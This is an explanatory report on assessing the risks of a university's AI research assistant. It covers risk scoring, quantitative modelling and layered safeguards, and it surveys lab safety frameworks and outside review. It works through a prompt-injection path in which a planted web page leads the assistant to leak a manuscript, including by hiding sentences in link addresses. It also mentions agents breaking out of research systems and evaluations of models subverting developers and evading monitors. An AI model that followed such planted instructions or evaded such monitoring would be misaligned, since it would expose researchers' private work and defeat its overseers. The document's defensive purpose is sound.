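The university's risk register lists the paths to harm, but its likelihood column is still blank. The assessor can fill it with scores, such as 4 out of 5, or with estimates in real units, such as 0.12 leaks a year. A team can score dozens of risks in an afternoon. Estimates in real units take much longer, but the university can compare them directly with its acceptance limit of 0.02 serious leaks a year.

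### Scoring a research assistant from 1 to 5

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate risk scoring on an imaginary research assistant called Researcher. It searches the web but holds no private data and cannot run code.

Khoo and colleagues begin with a general register of risks for AI agents. Each entry combines an element of the system, a way it can fail, and the resulting kind of harm, which they call a hazard. The element may be a component such as memory, a design choice such as access controls, or a capability. The failure may be the agent's own mistake, manipulation by an outsider, or a faulty tool. For example, the entry for prompt injection pairs web search with manipulation by an outsider, which can lead to almost any kind of harm. They suggest including only risks that research or real cases support. This keeps the register short but leaves out any harm that nobody has documented yet.

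The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. The company in the example sets cut-offs of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and a risk needs controls (their word for safeguards) only if it reaches both. In the main text, Khoo and colleagues say that 38 risks apply to Researcher, that ten of these reach both cut-offs, and that the ten call for 17 controls. An appendix sets out the scores with a reason for each. These are five of them:

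| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Main reason for the likelihood score | Needs controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through websites | 4 | 5 | Real cases exist, and the attacker needs no access | Yes |
| Invented content | 4 | 5 | Studies show that models often do this | Yes |
| Controversial content | 3 | 4 | A user can easily ask for it | Yes |
| Poisoned memory | 3 | 1 | Only the system's owner can update the memory | No |
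| Untrusted text in the system's instructions | 2 | 1 | Markers separate the user's text from the instructions | No |

### Two lists that do not match

In the December 2025 version of the framework, Khoo and colleagues name ten risks in the main text, but these do not fully match the risks they mark as relevant in the appendix. The appendix has 28 rows instead of 38, and one risk appears twice, with an impact of 1 in one row and 2 in the other. Nine risks reach both cut-offs, and only three of them are among the ten in the main text.

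The other seven are wrong for different reasons. Two, RISK-009 and RISK-017, have low scores in the appendix, which marks them as not relevant. Three concern choosing between tools, operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and using unfamiliar software interfaces, none of which Researcher can do. The last two are numbered 053 and 054, but the register ends at 046. The most likely explanation is that somebody shortened and renumbered the register after writing the example. The paper's other example, a coding agent, supposedly has 48 applicable risks, which is also more than the register contains.

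A mistake like this matters because the list determines which controls are put in place. A team that worked from the main text would protect Researcher against attacks through a mouse and keyboard it does not have. It would miss the controls for invented content, such as a feature that lets users check answers against their sources, even though invented content has one of the highest pairs of scores in the appendix. An auditor who later found 17 controls in place would have no reason to suspect that several were wrong. The university can avoid this by giving each risk a permanent number and using a spreadsheet to produce the list of relevant risks from the scores, instead of copying it by hand.

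The reasons in the appendix also conflict. Khoo and colleagues give poor alignment an impact of only 2 because a person will verify what Researcher writes, but they give unqualified advice a 4 because users are likely to trust what it writes. An assessor who settled this by watching how people use the reports would have to change one of the scores.

Some low scores depend on safeguards already in place. For example, untrusted text in the system's instructions gets a likelihood of 1 because Researcher separates it from the instructions with markers, which are the main control for that risk. The low score puts the risk below the cut-off, so the procedure doesn't require anyone to keep the markers. The university therefore scores each risk twice, without its safeguards and with them.

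### Why people object to risk matrices, and why they keep them

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The best-known critique of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, argues that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. The problem is worst when frequent harms are mild and severe ones are rare, which is common in safety work.

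Khoo and colleagues describe their scales in words, with likelihood running from "very rare" to "very likely" and severity from minimal to catastrophic. The university can attach figures to the scores to see what Cox meant.

| Score | Times a year | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.001 | Under $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
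| 4 | 0.1 to 1 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 5 | Over 1 | Over $1 million |

Suppose the assistant ruins an average of 0.11 experiments a year, at $110,000 each. The expected loss is $12,100 a year, and the harm scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. Suppose it also loses the university an average of 0.09 patents a year, at $950,000 each. That expected loss is $85,500 a year, about seven times as much, but the harm scores only 3 for likelihood. With the cut-offs from the Researcher example, the university would add controls for the ruined experiments and ignore the lost patents. The same rule would ignore a catastrophe that scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood.

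The Researcher scores are also close together. Of the nine relevant risks, four score 4 and 5, another four score 4 and 4, and one scores 3 and 4. These scores would give a manager with money for three controls very little help in deciding where to spend it.

Some of the likelihood scores measure only whether a harm is possible. Prompt injection gets a 5 because attackers have used it in several real cases and need no access to the system. This shows that the attack can work, but not how many times a year it will happen to this assistant.

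People keep using matrices because they take little effort and make a team go through the whole list of harms. A laboratory manager with no training in statistics can challenge a score, and a central office can compare forms from 20 departments. A matrix can also separate risks that differ greatly in importance, such as a leaked manuscript and a slow search, without a probability model. When there is almost no evidence, a detailed calculation may only make a guess look precise.

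As a compromise, Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed wide bands for likelihood and severity, each covering a known range of odds or harm. This keeps scoring fast but lets people check whether a score was right. The university's table takes a similar approach, using the matrix to sort the register and including a calculated figure for any risk that could affect the release decision.

### Six steps from a scenario to a number

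*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method for making such calculations. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, developed the method by borrowing from nuclear safety and finance.

1. Choose the scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, which they reduce by asking what has happened before, what is plausible and where AI would help most.
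2. Build a model of each scenario. For a deliberate attack, the yearly harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. They then split the chance of success into steps.
3. Estimate every figure for the baseline, in which the attackers have little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. In practice these are benchmarks, because trials with people cost more and go out of date with each new model.
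5. Ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers. A computer picks a value for each figure from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible totals. Statisticians call this a *Monte Carlo simulation*.

In the last step, each repetition uses only one expert's figures. If one expert thinks there are many weak attackers and another thinks there are a few strong ones, mixing their figures could produce a scenario with many strong attackers, which neither expert believes in.

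It takes judgement to decide how finely to divide the steps. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and a detailed model shows where a defence would help. But every extra step multiplies the estimated chance of success by a number below one. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole path has a 35% chance, and an attacker who finds a way round one of the steps has a better chance than that. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that an attacker could skip, and avoid counting the same obstacle twice.

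Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker has two ways into a network and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.3), or 51%. This holds only if the two are independent. If the same careful administrator guards against both, the chance is lower.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad baseline figures. They changed three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned him that some of the probabilities might be false. He objected to all three, suggesting 60% for a step whose estimate they had raised from 50% to 85%. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, he had been warned, and a count of his objections to the nine genuine figures would have made the test stronger.

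### Asking experts for numbers

No records exist for most of these figures, so the method relies on *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses its biggest disagreements. Afterwards, each expert makes a second estimate alone, without having to agree with the others, and the researchers combine the second estimates.

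For each estimate, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, then their best guess, and then how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less overconfident than starting from a single number and adding a margin.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. They approached 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one model, in which a criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. The model had ten figures to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. A single model can take up to a month of part-time work.

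The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The odd answers included one expert's figure of a third of the baseline, as though AI would hinder the attackers, and another's identical estimates for every level of AI ability. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but other outliers were as confident as the rest of the group.

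Because experts are scarce, the group also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth as large. Differences in quantities grow when the quantities are multiplied, so if three are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. We don't know which set of estimates is closer to the truth. For the other eight attacks, the language model alone estimated AI's effect, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

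In seven of the nine models, AI raised the expected damage above the baseline. The increase came mostly from more attempts in some attacks and from a higher chance of success per attempt in others. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The figures are also out of date, because they based the "current" level of AI on models available in October 2025, nearly a year before GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's top cybersecurity rating.

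In at least one case that researchers could check, the laboratory trial, experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help the novices. That is a reason to treat expert estimates as a starting point and replace them with measurements where possible.

### What nobody yet knows how to do

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list the remaining obstacles to these estimates. The most basic problem is inadequate data. Benchmarks do not measure how often people will use a capability for harm, and incident records rarely show what part AI played. The baseline without AI will also soon be hard to measure, because attackers who work without AI are becoming rare.

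Every risk model also covers only a few chosen scenarios, so its total leaves out the rest and is best read as a lower bound. That is good enough for deciding which safeguard helps most, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound.

The models also leave out changes over time. In a real attack, defenders respond, attackers change their approach, and both sides may have new tools within months. An assessor could add these changes to the model, but each one requires more figures that nobody has measured. Many participants doubted that the extra detail was worth adding when the evidence is so limited.

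The hardest problem is checking the result. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the parts that can be checked, for example by comparing one step of a model with a trial in which novices try that step. They also suggest building several different models of the same risk. If the models give different estimates of the total risk but all rank one safeguard above another, the university can act on that ranking.

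A language model used to estimate the risks of an AI system may share that system's blind spots, and a more capable model might slant its answers.

A university can estimate the risk of a leak better than someone modelling a pandemic can estimate its risk, because the university can test most of the steps that lead to a leak.

### The leaked manuscript in numbers

On the leak path, someone plants a web page with instructions for the assistant to send out unpublished work. The assessor gives a figure to each of the path's four steps. The figures here are invented.

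| Step | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens a planted page | 2 a year | Judgement of five staff |
| It follows the instruction | 0.3 | Tests |
| A manuscript is open at the time | 0.25 | Records of the tasks researchers set |
| It sends part of the manuscript out | 0.8 | Tests, including emails a researcher approves |

2 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.12 leaks a year

0.12 leaks a year × $200,000 a leak = $24,000 a year

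That is about one leak every eight years, or an 11% chance of at least one in any given year. This rate is six times the acceptance limit and slightly more than the 0.1 leaks a year that researchers already cause with their personal chatbots. The true total is higher, because this estimate covers only one path and excludes leaks through planted emails, infected PDFs and wrong attachments.

The figure of 0.25 is for an assistant that sees only uploaded files and the messages a researcher selects. If it could search her whole mailbox, it would nearly always find a manuscript, so the figure would be close to 1 and the total would be about 0.48 leaks a year.

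The cost of $200,000 is an average, and individual leaks could differ widely from it. Perhaps nine leaks in ten cost $20,000 in staff time and apologies, while the tenth costs $1.82 million because a company loses interest in a patent. A department that set aside $24,000 a year would be in serious trouble after the tenth. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own method probably understates risks of this shape, and recommend modelling the extreme cases separately. The university gives the expensive leak its own row, with an expected frequency of 0.012 a year. It does not convert harm to people into dollars, so if a leaked draft would expose volunteers, it records how many in the register.

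### Conditional probabilities and shared causes

Each figure after the first is a *conditional probability*, the chance that a step happens given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the assessor runs 200 test tasks, each with a planted page. The assistant follows the page's instruction in 60 of the 200 tasks (0.3), a manuscript is open in 15 of those 60 (0.25), and the assistant sends part of it out in 12 of those 15 (0.8). Multiplying the three figures gives 0.06, which matches the 12 leaks in 200 tasks.

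An assessor might mistakenly divide the 12 by all 200 runs and enter 0.06 for the last step instead of 0.8. The estimate would then be 2 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.06, or 0.009 leaks a year, which is less than half the acceptance limit. The university would release the assistant because of this error.

This method accounts for dependence between the steps as long as the figures come from the same runs. If they come from separate tests, a *shared cause* can distort the result. The attacker's skill is an obvious example, because a well-written instruction is more likely both to get the assistant's attention and to make it leak the manuscript. Suppose skilled attackers write one in five planted pages.

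| | Share of pages | Followed | Sent, once followed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| Unskilled attacker | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

Averaged over all the pages, the chance of following is still 0.3 and the chance of sending is still 0.8. Multiplying those averages gives 0.24, but multiplying the two chances for each page and then averaging gives 0.27. The leak rate is therefore 2 × 0.25 × 0.27, or 0.135 a year instead of 0.12.

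That correction is small. The more useful finding is that two thirds of the leaks come from the fifth of pages that carry skilled attacks, so a filter that stops every clumsy attack but no skilled one would prevent only a third of the leaks. Murray and colleagues handle shared causes in much the same way, by adding the cause to the model and letting the steps depend on it. They could not do this for every pair of figures. Jackson and colleagues point out that five figures make ten pairs and ten figures make 45, and that most current models treat the figures as independent.

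### Which figure deserves more evidence

The university asks five staff (a security officer, a librarian, two researchers and a lawyer) how many planted pages the assistant would open in a year. Their first answers are 0.5, 1, 2, 6 and 20. When they discuss these, they find that the two with the highest answers were counting every page with hidden text, including advertisers' attempts to promote a product. The others were counting only pages with hidden requests for unpublished work. They agree to count only those requests, and their answers settle around 2. But the lowest value that any of them considers plausible is 0.2, and the highest is 20.

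With 0.2 pages a year, the estimate is 0.012 leaks, which is within the limit. With 20 pages, it is 1.2 leaks, or 60 times the limit. The tests leave much less doubt about the other steps. With 60 successes in 200 runs, the chance of following an instruction is probably between 0.24 and 0.37. The last step was tested in only 15 runs, but its range is still only about 0.55 to 0.93. Another 200 tests would be easy to run and would make the report look more thorough, but they would not reduce the main uncertainty, which is the number of pages a year.

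The lopsided range also affects the best guess. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a formula that estimates the average from the lowest value, the highest value and the best guess, counting the best guess four times:

(0.2 + 4 × 2 + 20) ÷ 6 = 4.7 pages a year

At that rate there would be 0.28 leaks a year, costing about $56,000, more than twice the original estimate. The average is higher than the most likely value because the number of pages could be much higher than 2 but only a little lower. The university keeps 0.12 as its best guess and records the average next to it.

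The university can also work backwards from the limit of 0.02 leaks a year. The later steps multiply to 0.06, so the path stays within the limit only if the assistant opens no more than one planted page every three years, or one in 120,000 tasks. The staff then only have to decide whether the actual rate is above or below that, rather than estimate it exactly.

The university could measure how often the assistant opens planted pages by scanning every page it opens. If the scans found none in a year, the university could be 95% confident that the true rate was below three a year. That would rule out the worst estimates but would still allow 0.18 leaks a year. Showing that the rate is below one in three years would take nine years without a planted page, or one such year at each of nine similar universities that agreed to share their results. Sharing results would be slow to arrange, but it's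 the only option that would finish before the assistant was obsolete.

The university can make some decisions without this evidence. If it is comparing two safeguards that both act after the assistant has opened the page, the number of pages multiplies both results equally, so the same safeguard is better whether the assistant opens 0.2 pages a year or 20.

### The same path on a five-point scale

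On the university's bands, 0.12 leaks a year scores 4 for likelihood and $200,000 scores 4 for impact. The path reaches both cut-offs from the Researcher example, so it rightly gets controls. Khoo and colleagues' reasoning about prompt injection would put the likelihood at 5, because attackers have shown that the method works and need no access.

The scores don't show how uncertain the estimates are. The range from 0.012 to 1.2 leaks a year covers likelihood scores of 3, 4 and 5. An assessor who believed the lowest estimate would enter 3, and the path would drop off the list even though no one had learned more about planted pages.

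They also don't show whether the university has met its own limit. A likelihood of 3 covers 0.01 to 0.1 leaks a year, which includes the limit of 0.02. One safeguard might reduce the rate to 0.05 and another to 0.015. Both would lower the score from 4 to 3, but only the second would meet the limit.

Finally, a score of 4 does not show which step it depends on. With the calculation, the assessor can rerun the tests when the developer releases a new model, replace the 0.3 and the 0.8, and have a new estimate the same day. With only the score, the team would have to meet again to discuss whether 4 still seemed right. The university enters the score in the register to sort the rows, and puts the calculation, the range and the source of each figure beside it.

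## Choosing safeguards, deciding on release and keeping the assessment current

At 0.12 leaks a year, the path from a planted web page to a leaked manuscript carries six times the risk the university said it would accept. To reduce the risk, the assessor looks for a step in the path that the university can interrupt.

### Matching a safeguard to a step

| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | At the university | What gets past it |
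|---|---|---|---|
| Remove access | The assistant opens a file or sends something out | No web requests while a private file is open | Anything the researcher sends out herself |
| Limit users | Someone with a motive gets an account | Accounts close on the day a contract ends | Insiders and stolen accounts |
| Train refusals | The model agrees to help | The developer does this; the university can only test it | Requests split into innocent pieces |
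| Filter | Bad text reaches the model, or bad output reaches a reader | A program looks up every reference | Real papers that the assistant has misread |
| Monitor | A harmful sequence continues unnoticed | Alerts about unusual file activity | Harm that is complete within minutes |
| Prepare a response | The harm spreads or happens again | An off switch and a list of people to call | The harm already done |

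A safeguard is most useful at a step that every version of the path has to pass. If web pages are filtered, a planted instruction can still reach the assistant in four other ways, such as by email. But any such attack has to send the manuscript out, and the assistant has only a few ways to send anything. Closing those channels works however cleverly the attacker words the instruction, whereas the wording rule that testers added to AI-Q left at least one successful attack in every scenario they retested.

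Monitoring can be slow and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A manuscript can leak in under a second, so even this system might act too late to stop the first leak and only prevent the next one.

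A prepared response can still reduce the damage. The university names someone who can switch off the assistant outside working hours, and it keeps a list of the co-authors and funders to tell. If the manuscript describes an invention, the university's patent office tries to file an application before a rival can use the leak. That might reduce the loss from the rare $1.82 million leak to that of an ordinary one.

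### Closing the way out

The university decides that once the assistant opens private material, such as an uploaded file or an email, the software around the model will block all searches, web requests and outgoing messages until the task ends. The connection to the rented model has to stay open, so the university's contract must cover what the developer does with the text it receives.

A researcher who wants to compare her manuscript with recent papers has the assistant collect the papers first. If the manuscript then suggests another search, she has to start a new task and type the search terms herself, which some researchers will find irritating.

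The assessor tests the block in 100 runs, each starting at the point where the assistant has a manuscript open and has already followed a planted instruction. Part of the manuscript gets out in five. Each time, the assistant puts a sentence into the address of a link in its report, and the tester playing the researcher clicks the link. The last factor in the estimate therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.05:

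2 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0075 leaks a year

That is one leak in about 133 years, which is below the limit of 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. With 100 runs, the true value of the last factor could be from about 0.02 to 0.11, but even 0.11 would keep this path under the limit. The estimate depends more on how many planted pages the assistant opens. At 20 a year, the highest figure the staff considered plausible, it rises to 0.075 leaks a year, almost four times the limit.

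### Layers that fail together

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still help. The layers provide more protection together if they fail for different reasons.

Suppose the university buys two filters that look for planted instructions. Each misses 5% of clumsy attacks and 80% of skilled ones, and skilled attackers write one planted page in five. Each filter alone misses 20% of planted pages (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8). Multiplying 20% by 20% suggests that only 4% would get past both. But a page that beats one filter is probably a skilled attack, and so will probably beat the other:

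0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.13

The pair misses 13% of planted pages, more than three times the figure from simple multiplication. Combining one filter with the traffic block works much better, and only about 1% of planted pages would get past both (0.2 × 0.05). The block doesn't read the page, so good wording alone won't defeat it. The true figure may still be higher than 1%, because a skilled attacker is more likely to think of hiding a sentence in a link. The assessor should therefore measure the block's 0.05 miss rate using the best attacks available.

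Layers can share other weaknesses, such as one administrator's password or one faulty update. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems. It also redesigned its network controls so that one compromised task or supporting service cannot by itself open a route to the internet. It now has teams of its strongest models try to break out. For a simpler version, the university can ask what single event would disable both layers in each pair, then switch off one layer in a test and see whether the other works alone.

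### The university's decision

The committee set a limit but didn't say whether to compare it with the best guess, the average or the upper end of the range, and the choice now changes the answer. The limit also covers the other ways a manuscript could leak through the assistant, which the assessor estimates would add 0.005 leaks a year with the block in place.

| Planted pages opened a year | Leaks a year, this path | Leaks a year, all paths | Within the limit of 0.02? |
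|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (best guess) | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 4.7 (average) | 0.018 | 0.023 | No |
| 20 (upper end) | 0.075 | 0.080 | No |

The committee has three options. One is to release the assistant with the block and allow confidential files. This might reduce leaks overall, because researchers already cause 0.1 leaks a year by using their personal chatbots. If the assistant replaced half of that use, it would prevent 0.05 leaks a year and cause about 0.0125. At the upper end of the estimate, though, it would cause more leaks than it prevented.

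It could release the assistant for use without confidential files. Researchers could still use it for literature reviews and published data, but not for comments on their drafts. Some would upload manuscripts anyway. If a tenth of the tasks that would otherwise involve a manuscript still did, the figure of 0.25 would fall to 0.025. Even with 20 planted pages a year, this path would then cause only 0.0075 leaks a year.

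The university could instead gather evidence before releasing anything, but it would have to rely on other universities that had already released a similar assistant. The missing figure is how many planted pages the assistant opens in real use, and the university can't observe that without users.

The committee decides to release the assistant without access to confidential files and to scan every page it opens. It also removes the email connection, which answers the scope's question about which tool to remove first. Because the assistant can't read confidential files, researchers may keep pasting manuscripts into chatbots, and a committee concerned only with the total number of leaks could reasonably choose full release. This committee rejects full release because it would exceed the limit they set before seeing the results.

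The committee also decides in advance to allow manuscripts once it is 95% confident that the assistant opens no more than four planted pages a year. With the block in place, that is the number at which all the leak paths together reach the limit. A year in which the scans find none would be enough, provided they miss nothing, but if the true rate is two a year, the chance of finding none in a year is only 14%. If nine similar universities pooled their counts, they would have about a 95% chance of reaching the required confidence in one year.

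### The order of work in the EU Code

To account for uncertainty, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced models to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's official text, sets out the work in four steps.

1. Identify the risks and write scenarios for each. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation.
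2. Analyse each risk. This has five elements: gathering information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records; testing the model; modelling how harm could happen; estimating its probability and severity; and monitoring the model after release.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. Developers define measurable tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
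4. If the risk is not acceptable, add safeguards or restrict the release, then start again from identification.

The safety margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people bypass. The developer then explains its decision in a Model Report, which it gives to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one.

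Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would use fines to enforce the Act's obligations on providers of general-purpose models. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

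These duties fall on the university's supplier, but the university can use the same method. A model that complies with the Code may not meet the university's own standard, because the Code lets developers describe a risk in words such as "moderate", and developers choose their own acceptable level. CSET notes that setting the risk tiers beforehand stops developers from adjusting them just before a release. Developers can still choose lenient tiers at the start. They have to publish summaries of their reports only in limited circumstances, so the university may need to ask for the details.

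### How three companies decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its rules on capability thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In August 2026, as Astra approached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Most of the existing document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since described newer practices in separate posts, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release.

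OpenAI has another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal requirements in the EU and California. When publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic revised its February 2026 policy several times that year, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It requires Anthropic to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the risk that remains after safeguards and stating whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

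Anthropic's reason is that if one company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the new policy's lead authors, says that earlier versions made it easy to think Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

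*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind rule that internal councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google DeepMind may have changed the rule since then.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A model reaches High or Critical | A regular report, or a significantly more capable model | A model reaches an alert threshold |
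| What the company must produce | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A risk estimate and a judgement about benefits | A response plan |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Internal safety or compliance councils |

When Anthropic's argument depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These frameworks all concern very large harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

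### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

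A risk register begins with what could go wrong, whereas a safety case begins with the claim that the system is safe enough. If the university wanted to allow confidential files now, its case would look like this:

- Claim: the assistant will cause no more than 0.02 serious leaks a year.
  - The traffic block stops at least 95% of attempts to send a manuscript out. Evidence: 100 test runs.
  - The assistant opens no more than four planted pages a year. Evidence: the judgement of five staff.
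  - All other leak paths add no more than 0.005 leaks a year. Evidence: tests of planted emails and PDFs, and a count of wrong attachments.

Readers can see from this that the claim about planted pages has the weakest support. In a long report, they might have missed this weakness after reading a confident paragraph about the traffic block.

Safety cases can be biased because the people who write them usually want the system approved. The university has paid for the licences, and a developer has a product to sell. They can mislead without lying by choosing easy tests, or by looking for supporting evidence and stopping once there seems to be enough. CSET makes a related point about developers that choose their own risk limits, and GovAI notes that Anthropic's reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

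The choice of measure can have the same effect. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model passes a set capability limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI computes its published values with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

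### What outside review can add

An outside reviewer can look for evidence that the author of an assessment did not want to find. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations may receive access to training data, source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

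Apollo's work shows how reviewers can test a safety case claim by claim. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that a team of six will examine over four months: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that models do not attempt subversion in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

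Critics say the access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee outside Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of review, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

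The restriction on staff contact is serious because employees often know which tests nobody ran. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

Anthropic's policy has stricter rules on who may review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. But a full outside review is required only if the trust requests one, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research and leaves out information an outside researcher would need. The August report could therefore appear without one.

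Outside review therefore reduces the author's bias but does not remove it, because the company still chooses or approves the reviewers and limits what they see. To get a useful review more cheaply, the university gives another university's security team a closed copy of the system and a week to try to make it reveal a marked sentence from an invented manuscript. The team reports to the committee, not to the staff who bought the assistant, and the committee attaches any disagreement to the final report in the team's own words.

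### What the report contains

The Code's Model Report is a good starting point for the university, although much of it concerns how a developer trained the model. The university's report contains:

- the scope, including the model version, settings, tools, users, baseline and acceptance limit;
- the access table and the paths to harm, including those the assessor considered and left out;
- each estimate with its range and the source of every figure;
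- test results with and without the safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test;
- what each safeguard does not stop, and which safeguards could fail together;
- the residual risk and the safety margin;
- the outside reviewers' findings;
- the decision, the people who made it, their reasons and any dissent;
- the conditions under which the decision would no longer hold.

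The random examples, which the Code also requires, let a reader check whether a run described as successful really succeeded. People are most likely to leave out the conditions. These are easier to write on the day of the decision, when everybody still remembers which assumptions it depended on.

### What reopens the assessment

The university does not repeat the whole assessment after every change. It redoes the figures that the change could affect.

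| Event | What the assessor redoes | Until that is finished |
|---|---|---|
| New model or reasoning setting | Capability tests, and how often the assistant follows planted instructions | Stay on the old version if possible |
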